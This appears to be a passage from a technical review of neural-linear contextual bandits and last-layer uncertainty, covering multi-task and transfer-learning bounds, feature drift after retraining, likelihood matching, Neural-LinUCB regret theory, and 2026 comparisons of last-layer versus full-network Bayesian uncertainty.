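Data from related tasks can help in learning the feature map. In the simplest model, each of M tasks has its own weight vector in d dimensions, and all of these vectors lie in an unknown k-dimensional subspace, with k smaller than d. The feature map is the projection onto that subspace, so each task's head needs only k weights. Learning the tasks separately requires estimating Md numbers, while learning them together requires estimating about kd for the map and Mk for the heads. With d = 512, k = 10 and M = 100, that is 51,200 numbers compared with 6,120.

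Hu and colleagues construct a confidence set whose squared radius grows with the smaller count, up to logarithmic factors. The set remains valid even though the map and heads are fitted to the same data, because it accounts for every possible subspace. For any fixed subspace, the usual bound on accumulated noise applies. The proof places a fine grid over all subspaces and requires the bound to hold at every grid point. The logarithm of the number of grid points is of order kd, which is small enough for linear maps.

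Over T rounds per task, the total regret is of order M√(dkT) + d√(kMT), compared with Md√T when each task is learned separately. The table gives the average regret per task per round after a million rounds, again for d = 512 and k = 10 and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Tasks | Learned separately | Learned together | Map known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
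| 100 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Ten tasks are too few for pooling to help, since ten vectors generally span ten dimensions. With more tasks, learning the map adds less to the bound for each task, but the bound never falls below 0.07, seven times the rate for a known map. Hu and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches their upper bound when d is larger than M. For larger numbers of tasks, it is unclear how much of the remaining gap is unavoidable.

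The result covers only linear maps. It also assumes that the algorithm can find the exact minimum of a least-squares problem over all subspaces and heads, and then optimize over the confidence set. Hu and colleagues know of no efficient way to do this.

### Transfer to a new task

A different question is whether a map learned from old tasks works for a new one, as when engineers train features on several robots and fit only the head on the next. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, analyse a two-stage procedure for this. It first fits one shared map and a separate head for each of t training tasks, with n samples per task. It then freezes the map and fits a new head on m fresh samples from the new task, which is again a form of sample splitting. Up to logarithms, the expected loss on the new task exceeds the best possible by at most the order of

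(1/ν)·√((C_map + t·C_head)/(nt)) + √(C_head/m)

where C_map and C_head measure the complexity of the possible maps and heads. The second term is the cost of fitting a head when the map is known, and the first is the cost of having learned the map.

The number ν measures *task diversity*. If no training task uses the third feature, for example, the model cannot learn that feature from the training data and will fail on a new task that depends on it. For linear heads, ν is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the average of θθᵀ over the training tasks, so the heads together have to cover all directions. Hu and colleagues need no such condition because they measure regret only on the tasks that supplied the data, where an unused direction does not increase regret.

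For logistic regression with a linear map from 512 inputs to 10 features, 1,000 samples from the new task make the second term about 0.1. Without the shared map, the corresponding figure is about 0.7. But if the heads have length at most 1, the eigenvalue cannot exceed 1/10, which multiplies the first term by at least ten. Reducing that term to 0.1 takes about 2 billion training samples, for example 5,000 tasks with 400,000 samples each. These figures ignore constants and are upper bounds, so transfer may work with far less data.

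The theory also covers deep networks with tanh units, but the bound is very loose. It contains the product of the layers' norms and the sixth power of the last feature layer's norm. A layer's norm here is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any of its units. If each unit in the last feature layer has 64 incoming weights of size 0.1, that layer's norm is 6.4 and its sixth power is about 69,000. The term for the new head then stays above 1 until the new task has almost 5 billion samples. Tripuraneni and colleagues expect that the dependence on this layer's norm can be improved.

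They also assume that all tasks share one input distribution, that the true map is in the network class, and that training finds the exact minimum of the training loss, which ordinary gradient descent does not guarantee. Even when these assumptions hold, the bound limits only the average loss over inputs, while the theorem of Lin and colleagues requires a limit on the error at every input.

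## Does any guarantee survive if the network keeps training?

Many neural-linear systems keep training the network every few hundred rounds, or even every round, while the head relies on a matrix V and an estimate θ̂ built from earlier observations. Each retraining changes the features of a given input, which is called *feature drift*. The head's confidence set remains valid if the new features are an invertible linear transformation of the old ones. For other kinds of drift, the known regret theorems assume networks so wide that the weights hardly move.

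### Old statistics in new coordinates

V and θ̂ describe the data using the features of the network they were computed with. In the earlier example with two features and nine observations at (1, 0), V is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, and θ̂ is (1.8, 0). Suppose retraining swaps the two features. The nine inputs now have features (0, 1), and an unfamiliar input moves from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The stored V gives the unfamiliar input a width of 0.32 instead of 1.00, and the stored head predicts 1.8 for it, although the data contain no information about it.

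A swap is linear, so the damage is easy to undo. Let the new features be φ′ = Aφ, with the same invertible matrix A for every input. Then

V′ = AVAᵀ and θ̂′ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹θ̂

The true weights change in the same way as θ̂, so every prediction stays the same. So does every width, because

φ′ᵀV′⁻¹φ′ = φᵀAᵀ(AVAᵀ)⁻¹Aφ = φᵀV⁻¹φ

The ellipsoid therefore carries over with the same β, and the system needs none of the old data. This holds even if training chose A by fitting the noise in the outcomes, because the ellipsoid still contains exactly the same functions of the input. The ridge penalty must change from λI to λAAᵀ. A system that adds a new λI instead needs a new bound on the length of the true weights, because the change of coordinates may have made them longer.

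If A is not invertible, the network has merged directions that used to be distinct, and the new features may no longer be able to represent the true function. If the change is not linear, V does not hold enough information to compute V′. Suppose the only feature changes from x to x³. One observation at x = 1 adds 1 to V, and so do four observations at x = 0.5 together. But the single observation adds 1 to V′, while the four together add about 0.06. Realizability also fails, because a nonzero multiple of x is not a multiple of x³.

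An approximately linear change preserves some of the information. Suppose Aφ differs from the new features by a vector of length at most ρ on each of n old inputs. If the transformed statistics give a total squared component μ along some direction, the true total is only guaranteed to be at least (√μ − ρ√n)², provided √μ is larger than ρ√n. For feature vectors of length 1 that use all d dimensions evenly, and a rotation A, μ is n/d. The guaranteed total reaches zero when ρ is 1/√d, which is 0.125 for 64 features and 0.044 for 512. More data does not help, because √μ and ρ√n both grow in proportion to √n.

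Recomputing the regression on all the stored data after each retraining, as Riquelme and colleagues do, keeps V up to date but violates the predictability condition. Restarting the regression at every retraining and fitting the head only to outcomes that arrive afterwards satisfies the condition. If the periods between retrainings double in length and we split δ across them, all the confidence sets hold simultaneously. However, each restart discards everything the head had learned, and the approximation error of each new feature map is unknown.

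### How linear is the drift in real networks?

*Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (Kim, Kim and Sohn, 2025) defines *representation discrepancy* as the largest distance between old and new features on a given data set, after a linear map has brought the new features as close as possible to the old ones. If this distance is D, then on that data set every head θ on the old features has a counterpart on the new ones whose predictions differ by at most ‖θ‖·D, so retraining adds at most that much to the misspecification. The measure does not limit the error on other inputs.

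Kim and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on 50 image classification tasks, one after another. To see what the features still contained, they fitted a new linear classifier for the first task. Its accuracy fell over roughly the next ten tasks and then levelled off. The discrepancy tracked this drop in accuracy closely, with an R² of 0.88 on one data set and 0.74 on the other. Accuracy fell faster and further in deeper layers, and more slowly in wider networks.

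Neural-linear models take their features from the deepest layer, where drift is usually strongest. Large language models show the same pattern. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares the features of a 32-billion-parameter model before and after fine-tuning, using a similarity score that is 1 if they differ only by rotation and scale. The score stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that the maximum feature drift during reinforcement learning was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. Neither measure separates linear from nonlinear change.

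A more direct test is to apply the formula for linear drift and see whether it helps. Rao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Compensating Distribution Drifts in Class-incremental Learning of Pre-trained Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned an image model on ten tasks in sequence and stored only the feature mean and covariance Σ for each class. After each task, they fitted a linear map A from old to new features on the current task's images and replaced each Σ with AΣAᵀ. The table gives the percentage accuracy on all classes after the last task, for a model pretrained on labelled images.

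| Data set | No correction | Linear map | Linear map fitted with extra images | Slightly nonlinear map | Training on all tasks at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 83.1 | 87.5 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 93.6 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 68.6 | 76.9 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 82.7 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 76.6 | 71.5 | 77.0 | 78.7 | 88.4 |
| Cars-196 (car models) | 54.5 | 46.8 | 73.0 | 74.1 | 83.8 |

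On birds and cars, the linear correction was worse than no correction. Much of the problem was too little data to fit A, since unlabelled images from other sources brought the linear map close to the nonlinear one. A car task has about 800 training images, while a map between two sets of 768 features has about 590,000 entries.

These accuracies are weak evidence about confidence sets, because a classifier can tolerate errors that would invalidate an interval. Rao and colleagues report that the linear map leaves large errors in the predicted features. With 768 evenly used features, the bound above allows errors of less than 4% of a feature vector's length.

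Other systems already use the same formula. *DuoCL* (Arockiaraj, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) updates a ridge regression head with every batch of a data stream and periodically retrains the features on a small sample. It fits the linear map on that sample and transforms the head's stored sums. This was up to 4 percentage points more accurate than frozen features on corrupted images, but less accurate on one test with sketches (58.0% against 59.1%). The experiments do not test the transformation separately from the retraining, and they measure accuracy, not interval coverage. *From Joint Risk to Decision Invariance* (2026) adds a constant shift to the linear map.

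A system could also store some of the old data and refit the head on them. *Heads Collapse, Features Stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) shows that if the network kept training on even a small sample of old examples, a linear classifier fitted to plenty of data could still separate the old classes. The network's own head performed much worse, and the gap closed only when nearly all the old data were stored. With few stored examples, many boundaries classify all of them correctly, but most of these boundaries are wrong for the rest of the data. A good head may therefore still exist after drift even though the stored data are not enough to find it.

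### Likelihood matching

Zahavy and Mannor try to preserve the widths of the predictions without assuming they know A. Their bandit algorithm uses Thompson sampling on 50 features and stores only the last 100 observations for each action. It applies *likelihood matching* after each retraining.

1. The algorithm passes the stored inputs through the old and the new network.
2. It looks for a matrix V₀ that gives each stored input the same width as before, so that φ′ᵀV₀⁻¹φ′ = φᵀV⁻¹φ. These equations are linear in V₀⁻¹, so standard software can find the best positive semidefinite solution by least squares.
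3. It takes the weights of the retrained last layer as the prior mean for the head, uses V₀ for the prior's covariance, and continues from there.

In the harmless case, where the old and new features are both linear transformations of the raw input and all the matrices involved are invertible, the equations have a solution that reproduces the regression on the full data. In general, the equations leave V₀ largely undetermined, because a symmetric 50-by-50 matrix has 1,275 free entries and there are at most 100 equations per action. Many matrices therefore give the right widths for the stored inputs but different widths for other inputs.

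The method nevertheless works well in many experiments. Zahavy and Mannor tested it on a data set about the state of a space shuttle's radiators, retraining the network every 400 rounds. Without matching, regret jumped after each retraining, because the algorithm no longer had a record of which actions it had tried and explored the bad ones again. Matching removed most of these jumps. It improved the limited-memory algorithm on eight of ten data sets. On the other two, it earned less reward than an algorithm that restarted from the stored observations, for example 9,624 against 11,114 on a set of joke ratings.

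In *Online Limited Memory Neural-Linear Bandits with Likelihood Matching*, Nabati, Zahavy and Mannor (2021) take one training step per round and adjust the matrix at the same time. They compare several methods on eleven data sets, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best method gets 1.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Likelihood matching, 100 stored observations per action | 0.92 |
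| All data stored, regression recomputed after retraining | 0.91 |
| Old statistics kept without any correction | 0.83 |
| Restart from 100 stored observations per action | 0.59 |

Even uncorrected statistics were much better than a restart, so outdated information still helped choose actions. But the scores measure rewards, and an algorithm can earn high rewards with intervals that are far too narrow. In Nabati and colleagues' pseudocode, the matched matrix already reflects the stored observations, and the algorithm then adds them again in every round. The posterior would therefore narrow faster than the data justify.

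The theoretical argument requires strong assumptions. Zahavy and Mannor argue that the usual proof for Thompson sampling still holds if every feature map produced during training is realizable and the matching is exact. They admit that assuming realizability defeats the purpose of using a neural network, since anyone who already has such features doesn't need to learn them, except to compress the input. Nabati and colleagues allow each feature map an error of up to ε, but concede that even this assumption may be too strong in practice. They use it to motivate the algorithm, not to bound its regret.

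They also measured drift with the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), which compares two inputs by taking the inner product of the network's gradients with respect to all its weights at those inputs. If the kernel stays constant during training, the network behaves like a linear model on fixed features. In networks with hidden layers of 50 to 1,024 units, the kernel kept changing for much of training, though less in the wider networks.

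### Neural-LinUCB: a theorem for changing features

Xu and colleagues proved a regret bound, which they describe as the first of its kind, for Neural-LinUCB, an algorithm that retrains its features. It applies the usual optimistic rule to the current network's features, multiplying the confidence width by α, and refits the head after each observation. Every H rounds, it retrains the network on all past data with n steps of gradient descent, always starting from the same random weights.

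The algorithm never recomputes the features of past observations in V, so after many retrainings V mixes features from many different networks.

The theorem makes three main assumptions about T rounds with K actions each:

- All inputs have length 1, and their coordinates come in equal pairs. Together with a symmetric choice of starting weights, this makes every feature zero at the start.
- At the starting weights, the gradients of the features at any two inputs differ by at most ℓ times the distance between the inputs.
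- The NTK matrix M over all TK available actions has no eigenvalue below some λ₀ greater than zero.

For a network with L hidden layers of width m, the regret is then at most

C₁·α_T·√(Td·log(1 + TG²/(λd))) + C₂·ℓL³d^(5/2)·T·E / m^(1/6)

up to further logarithmic factors in the second term. C₁ and C₂ are unspecified constants, G is a bound on the length of the features, and α_T has the same form as the radius β of the confidence ellipsoid. The first term is of order d√T, as for a linear bandit with known features.

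The second term is the price of using learned features. The proof writes the true reward as the output of a fixed head on the current features plus a correction, which depends on the gradients at the starting weights. This correction enters the confidence set exactly like a known approximation error, as a bias of the form V⁻¹ΣₛφₛΔₛ. Its size depends on the fitting error

E = √((r − r̃)ᵀM⁻¹(r − r̃))

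where r lists the true expected rewards of all TK available actions and r̃ lists what the network predicted for them at the time.

Regret of order √T requires E to stay bounded and m to be at least T³. For the 15,000 rounds in the experiments of Xu and colleagues, that is about 3.4 trillion units per layer, while their networks had 2,000. The second term shrinks with the sixth root of the width, which is only about 3.5 for 2,000 units, so halving the term takes a network 64 times as wide. With two hidden layers and nine features, the factor L³d^(5/2) is about 1,900. The second term is then about 8 million times the product of ℓ, E and the unknown constant, whereas regret over 15,000 rounds cannot exceed 15,000.

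E is also unlikely to stay bounded. The vectors r and r̃ gain K entries each round, so if prediction errors stay roughly the same size and have no special relation to the kernel, E grows like √T. The required width is then T⁶, or about 10²⁵. Nobody can check E in advance, because it depends on the predictions the network will make during the run.

### How far the weights may move

The proof requires the weights to stay extremely close to their random starting point. One of its lemmas limits their total movement to

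δ^(3/2) / (√m·T·n^(9/2)·L⁶·log³m)

With the values from the experiments and δ = 0.05, this is about 2 × 10⁻²⁶. A typical starting weight is about 0.04, so ordinary 64-bit arithmetic would round such a change away. The theorem also requires a step size of about 10⁻³⁴, times an unspecified constant, whereas the experiments used 10⁻⁵. The same lemma requires a width of at least δ⁻⁶H¹⁸L¹⁶log³(TK). The experiments retrain every H = 100 rounds, so H¹⁸ alone is 10³⁶.

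So the network in the theorem learns almost no features. The features start at zero and stay tiny, with a length on the order of 10⁻²⁴ for these values. Because the proof sets the ridge penalty λ to at least 1, a head on such small features can't learn anything noticeable in 15,000 rounds. An algorithm that learns nothing generally has regret proportional to T, which seems to conflict with a bound of order √T.

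The explanation appears to be a conflict between two assumptions. For the starting network, the squared distance between the gradients at two inputs is roughly m times

k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)

where k is the NTK. The eigenvalue assumption keeps this expression above 2λ₀, so the gradients differ by an amount of order √m. But inputs of length 1 are at most 2 apart, which means that ℓ must also grow at least like √m. Xu and colleagues treat ℓ as a constant. If it grows with √m, the second term no longer shrinks as the network gets wider, and the √T rate does not follow.

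The theorem shows that a linear bandit algorithm can mix features from different stages of training in one matrix, and that its regret increases only by the effect of the bias this introduces. If the bias is small, the √T rate still holds. The theorem does not show that the bias is small for a network that learns useful features during training.

In experiments with such a network, Neural-LinUCB had lower regret on three standard data sets than a linear bandit, the neural-linear method of Riquelme and colleagues, and NeuralUCB, which explores over all the weights. On the shuttle data it took 783 seconds, while NeuralUCB took 19,028. These runs used α = 0.02. For nine features and noise of scale 0.5, the theorem's formula gives an α above 7 by the end of the run, so the algorithm explored far less than the theorem requires.

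### Exploring over all the weights

NeuralUCB, the algorithm of Zhou and colleagues, avoids a drifting last layer by using the gradient of the network's output with respect to every weight as an input's feature vector. In the limit of infinite width, these gradients stay constant during training, so the theory of fixed features applies again. In *Neural Thompson Sampling* (2020), Zhang and colleagues proved a similar result for random exploration.

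There is now one feature per weight. A network with two hidden layers of the kind Xu and colleagues used, with width 2,000 and nine inputs, has 36,000 weights below the head, so V would have 1.3 billion entries. Xu and colleagues therefore kept only the diagonal of V for NeuralUCB, as Zhou and colleagues had done, and they say this may be one reason for its higher regret. In the comparison by Nabati and colleagues, NeuralUCB scored 0.56 on average and Neural Thompson Sampling scored 0.58, about the same as restarting from a small memory.

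The regret bounds for both algorithms are of order d̃√T, where d̃ is the effective dimension of the NTK matrix over all TK available actions. This replaces the number of weights, but it can be just as large. If every eigenvalue of the matrix is at least λ₀, as these theorems also assume, then

d̃ ≥ TK·log(1 + λ₀/λ) / log(1 + TK/λ)

For a fixed λ₀, the effective dimension therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of rounds. With 15,000 rounds, seven actions, λ = 1 and λ₀ = 0.1, it is at least 866, so d̃√T is at least about 106,000. The bound is then uninformative, because regret cannot exceed 15,000.

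A small effective dimension requires most eigenvalues to be close to zero, so λ₀ must shrink as data accumulate. But the bounds also assume that rᵀM⁻¹r stays limited, and M⁻¹ magnifies any part of the reward function along a direction with a small eigenvalue. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for reward functions that are smooth in the kernel's sense, meaning that a few leading directions describe them well. Some problems may meet this condition, but it is a strong assumption to make about an unknown function.

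*Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (Deb, Ban and colleagues, 2023) showed that the existing regret bounds for neural bandits either grow in proportion to T in the worst case or require contexts drawn independently from one distribution. A bound proportional to T does not guarantee learning, since an algorithm that never learns can achieve the same rate.

Later work has mostly improved how the bounds depend on noise. *Variance-Aware Linear UCB with Deep Representation for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Bui, Mallada and Liu, 2024) gives less weight to noisier observations in an algorithm that explores in the last layer. Its stronger guarantee assumes a known upper bound on the noise variance in every round, which the practical version has to estimate. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (Bae and Lee, 2025) covers yes-or-no rewards such as clicks. If 1/κ is the smallest variance any reward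 can have, the better of its two algorithms has regret of order d̃√(T/κ). This is a real gain when some outcomes are nearly certain, which makes κ large, but the bound is still proportional to the effective dimension d̃.

Deb and colleagues avoid the effective dimension in a different way. They add a small random perturbation to a wide network's predictions, prove that its total excess prediction error then grows only logarithmically with T, and use this to derive a bandit regret bound of order √(KT). Their algorithm decides how often to try each action using only the network's predictions, so the result bounds regret but doesn't provide a confidence set for the head.

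## Does uncertainty in the last layer alone understate the total?

A Bayesian last layer treats the weights below the head as exactly known, although training estimated them from the same limited data. Two papers from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning disagree about how much this matters. According to *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, the resulting uncertainty is too small, and the earlier layers can be used to correct it. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* compares the last layer with the whole network and finds no meaningful difference in the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

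### Evidence before 2026

For their 2018 comparison, Riquelme and colleagues designed the *wheel bandit*, a problem in which exploration is essential. Each context is a random point in a disk of radius 1, and there are five actions. The first always gives a reward of about 1.2. The other four give about 1.0, except that beyond a distance δ from the centre, one of them, determined by the quadrant, gives about 50. The share of contexts with the large reward is 1 − δ², which is 75% for δ = 0.5 but only 2% for δ = 0.99. An algorithm whose uncertainty shrinks too early keeps choosing the first action and never finds the large reward.

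In *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression* (2019), Ober and Rasmussen tested the neural-linear model on the UCI data sets, a standard collection of small regression problems. They also used "gap" versions, which withhold the middle range of an input variable from training and test on it. The model generally did well, but it needed careful hyperparameter tuning. A poor result for a last-layer method may therefore reflect poor tuning rather than the restriction to the last layer.

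In 2024, Harrison, Willes and Snoek introduced *variational Bayesian last layers* (VBLL), the variant that trains the network and the distribution over the head together. For regression with known noise variance σ², training minimises

Σₛ [(yₛ − m·φₛ)² + φₛᵀSφₛ] / 2σ² + KL

Here the head's weights have a normal distribution with mean m and covariance S. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far that distribution is from the prior. The term φₛᵀSφₛ, which ordinary training lacks, penalises features that leave the prediction uncertain at the training inputs. Gradient descent adjusts m, S and the network together, without drawing random weights.

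If the features are frozen, the minimum is at m = θ̂ and S = σ²V⁻¹, the usual posterior. VBLL therefore changes which features the network learns, but not the uncertainty that follows from given features. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* points out that, as a result, a VBLL classifier can represent uncertainty only about boundaries that are linear in the learned features.

### A correction from the earlier layers

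*Full linearization* extends the Bayesian treatment to every layer. It replaces the trained network with a first-order approximation that is linear in changes to the weights, with the output's gradients as coefficients. The gradient with respect to the head's weights is φ(x), and g(x) denotes the gradient with respect to all the other weights. Bayesian linear regression on the combined vector (g(x), φ(x)), whose inner products form the neural tangent kernel, then covers small changes in all the weights. This takes too much time and memory for large networks.

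*Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* approximates it at close to the cost of a last layer:

1. Compute φ and g at the training inputs. For large networks, a random projection compresses g.
2. Find the matrix A that minimises Σₛ‖g(xₛ) − Aφₛ‖², so that Aφ is the best linear prediction of g from the last-layer features.
3. Use Aφ(x) in place of g(x) for every input.

The result is again a regression on φ, but with a wider prior. If the ordinary last layer gives each weight a prior variance of 1, the corrected prior has covariance I + AᵀA, and the posterior variance of a prediction is

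φᵀ(Σₛ φₛφₛᵀ/σ² + (I + AᵀA)⁻¹)⁻¹φ

The ordinary last layer has I in place of (I + AᵀA)⁻¹. Since AᵀA has no negative eigenvalues, the corrected prior is at least as wide in every direction. The variance is therefore never smaller, which is the paper's main theorem.

In the two-feature example, the correction matters mainly in the direction with no observations. If AᵀA is three times the identity, the prior variance quadruples and λ falls from 1 to 0.25. After nine observations of (1, 0), the width for (1, 0) rises from 0.32 to 0.33, while the width for (0, 1) doubles from 1 to 2. With 64 features and 10,000 evenly spread observations, even an infinitely wide prior would widen the intervals by only 0.3%.

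The theorem compares two methods that start from the same unit prior. Tuning the prior of an ordinary last layer can make its variance as large as the other method's. But a single tuned scale cannot reproduce the shape of AᵀA, which widens the prior most where the earlier layers' gradients are large.

The correction also omits any part of g that φ cannot predict linearly. The paper bounds the resulting variance error by the size of the omitted part at the training and test inputs. In its networks, a few directions account for most of the kernel, but the paper acknowledges that this alone does not show that the last-layer features capture those directions.

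### Results on regression, bandits and unfamiliar data

The regression experiments use five UCI data sets and 20 random seeds. The score is the *negative log-likelihood*, the average negative logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to the true outcome. Lower is better, and intervals that are too narrow or too wide raise the score. A deep ensemble, listed for comparison, combines several networks trained from different random starting weights.

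| Data set | Last layer | Corrected last layer | VBLL | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (house prices) | 2.78 | 2.61 | 2.75 | 2.48 |
| Concrete (strength) | 3.39 | 3.10 | 3.19 | 3.15 |
| Energy (heating of buildings) | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Power (power plant output) | 2.82 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.75 |
| Wine (quality ratings) | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.98 |

The first two methods make the same predictions, so only their variances differ. On Concrete, the corrected variances give the true outcomes a typical density 34% higher than the uncorrected ones do. The gain on Boston is less certain. A version of the method that uses only part of the data scored 2.62 when it used 40% of the data, but 2.79 when it used 50% to 90%, which is no better than the uncorrected last layer.

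The paper also proves a bound on the error from using only part of the data. For the 51 last-layer features of these networks and 95% confidence, the bound requires at least 3.7 million sampled points, but the largest of the five data sets has about ten thousand. The evidence that small samples work well therefore comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

On the wheel bandit, the correction made a large difference. The table gives regret as a percentage of the regret of a random policy.

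| Method | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 1.2 | 5.3 | 55.8 |
| Corrected last layer | 0.5 | 2.6 | 21.8 |
| VBLL | 0.5 | 2.5 | 24.4 |
| Neural-linear | 1.1 | 4.3 | 52.6 |

The last two rows come from the 2024 paper on VBLL, so the training may have differed. Still, VBLL, which has no uncertainty in the earlier layers, did about as well as the corrected method. Restricting uncertainty to the last layer therefore can't by itself explain the high regret of the ordinary version.

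The third test's score, the AUROC, is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher variance than a random familiar one. For networks trained on red wines and tested on white ones, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.96, and VBLL reached 0.95. For an image classifier trained on everyday objects (CIFAR-10), the correction raised it from 0.88 to 0.91 on photographs of house numbers and from 0.62 to 0.65 on objects from other categories. The gains on the image tests are small, given standard errors of 0.01 to 0.02.

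### The last layer against the whole network

*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* compares the last layer with full linearization itself. Its theoretical measure is the *Bayes free energy*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the model assigned to all the outcomes before seeing them. For n outcomes it is

F = ½rᵀC⁻¹r + ½ log det C + (n/2) log 2π, with C = pK + σ²I

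where r lists the differences between the outcomes and the model's prior predictions, p is the prior variance of each weight, and K contains the inner products of the features for every pair of inputs. The first term is large if the outcomes are further from the predictions than C allows. The second is large if C allows for too much variation.

The theory uses random matrix theory, which describes the eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries, to calculate F as n and the width of every layer grow in a fixed ratio. It assumes that the network has random, untrained weights and that the outcomes are independent standard normal numbers, unrelated to the inputs. There is therefore nothing to learn, and the best a model can do is predict a variance of 1 for every outcome, which gives F = 1.42 per observation. If the layers are much wider than n, both versions reach this value with a suitable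 p.

The last-layer version does worse than the full version only when there are far more observations than units per layer. It then has too few features to account for n unrelated outcomes, so its predicted variance shrinks to σ². F approaches 4.8 per observation with σ² = 0.1 and 49 with σ² = 0.01. The full version has one feature per weight and can still reach 1.42. This case is common in practice. For example, ResNet-50, a standard image network, has 2,048 last-layer features, while ImageNet has 1.28 million training images.

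However, the loss arises only because the assumed noise variance is too low. The outcomes here are pure noise with variance 1, and with σ² = 1 the formula gives 1.42 for the last layer too.

The paper also reports F for networks during training. The last layer's F eventually fell below the full version's on artificial data, images and UCI regression problems. This is weak evidence that the last layer's variances are large enough. When a network fits its training data, r is close to zero, so F depends almost entirely on log det C, which is smaller when the model's predicted uncertainty is smaller. The full K is the last layer's K plus a contribution from the other layers. With the same p and σ², the last layer must therefore have the lower F once r is zero, even if its variances are far too small.

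### Experiments with trained networks

In the experiments, the method samples from either posterior by starting from the trained weights, adding random noise to the last layer's weights or to all of them, and refitting the linearized model by gradient descent. The spread of the refitted models' predictions measures the uncertainty. In regression, the last-layer posterior had a better negative log-likelihood than the posterior over all weights on seven of nine UCI data sets, although many of the differences were within the variation between runs.

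For classifiers, the table gives the AUROC for separating correct predictions from errors and from unfamiliar inputs. GPT-2 is an early language model, and the version used here has 124 million weights.

| Network and data | Errors: full / last layer | Unfamiliar inputs: full / last layer | Time: full / last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.770 / 0.826 | 0.792 / 0.838 | 7 min / 33 s |
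| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.813 / 0.811 | 0.796 / 0.773 | 22 h / 11 h |
| GPT-2, film reviews | 0.842 / 0.823 | not tested | 2.6 h / 0.3 h |

The difference for GPT-2 is within the variation over five runs. Memory use fell from 71 to 21 gigabytes for GPT-2 and from 66 to 15 for ImageNet.

In the detailed results, the full version tended to do slightly better on unfamiliar inputs. It was ahead in 13 of 16 comparisons, which covered eight combinations of network and data with two related scores for each. Its average advantage was 1% to 2%, but it reached 6% on the smallest networks. The last-layer version was slightly better on average at detecting the network's own errors.

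### Why the two results are compatible

The two papers treat the overall size of the variance differently. The theorem on the correction shows that adding the earlier layers increases the variance when the prior is held fixed. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* instead rescales each method's variance in its regression experiments to get the best calibration on held-out data, so the comparison depends only on how each method distributes variance across inputs. The AUROC likewise depends only on how a method ranks the inputs. A last layer can therefore be too confident with a unit prior but as good as the full version after tuning, which would also fit the findings of Ober and Rasmussen.

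The sampling method assumes noiseless outcomes, so the rescaled variance has to cover the noise as well as the uncertainty about the weights. Its size is therefore weak evidence of whether the original posterior was too narrow.

The theory does not answer the question either, because it describes random networks. The paper extends it to trained networks in only one case, a two-layer network trained with such small steps that the eigenvalues of K stay the same in the limit. Learning useful features generally changes these eigenvalues more than that.

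For some inputs, full linearization also has information that the last layer lacks. Suppose a network has two inputs and one feature, φ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and predicts θφ. In the training data, x₁ always equals x₂, and training ends at w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0 and θ = 1. The network has learned to use x₁, but x₂ would have worked equally well. The table gives the standard deviation of the prediction after 100 observations at (1, 1), with noise and prior variances of 1.

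| Method | At the familiar input (1, 1) | At the new input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Corrected last layer | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Full linearization | 0.10 | 1.63 |

The feature is 1 at both inputs, so no method that uses only φ can tell them apart. The correction fails here because x₂ looks like a copy of x₁ in the training data, and the matrix A treats it as one. The full version captures the difference because the gradient with respect to w₂ is x₂. The small average gaps in the experiments suggest that such cases were rare in the test data, but they could matter more to a planner that searches for unusual inputs.

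Even full linearization describes only small changes around one trained network. A second training run from different starting weights might find other features, which neither ICML method accounts for. For example, a rectified linear unit that outputs zero for all the relevant inputs also has zero gradients there, so it adds nothing to the variance, although another run might have used it. Comparing two approximations around the same network cannot establish the suggestion in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* that a network's uncertainty comes from how it uses its features and not from the features themselves.

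Deep ensembles sample different training runs. In the survey by Gillis and Trappenberg, methods that explore several distinct training solutions consistently give the strongest uncertainty estimates. For a ResNet-50 trained on house numbers, one AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images was 0.957 with an ensemble, 0.935 with full linearization and 0.906 with the last layer. The ensemble took 17.5 hours and the last layer about five minutes. However, ensembles did not perform best on the Energy data set.

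The earlier layers can also change the shape of the predictive distribution. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* treats the weights of the last hidden layer as uncertain and compares the resulting distribution with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. With 128 units, the probability of any event differs between the two by at most 1.7 percentage points for an average test input and 6.4 points for the worst one. The differences are largest where training data are scarce. A 99% interval can therefore have the wrong coverage even when the method gets the variance right.

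### Calibration scores and guarantees

None of these studies, old or new, tests a confidence guarantee. They measure calibration, likelihood, the ranking of inputs, or reward.

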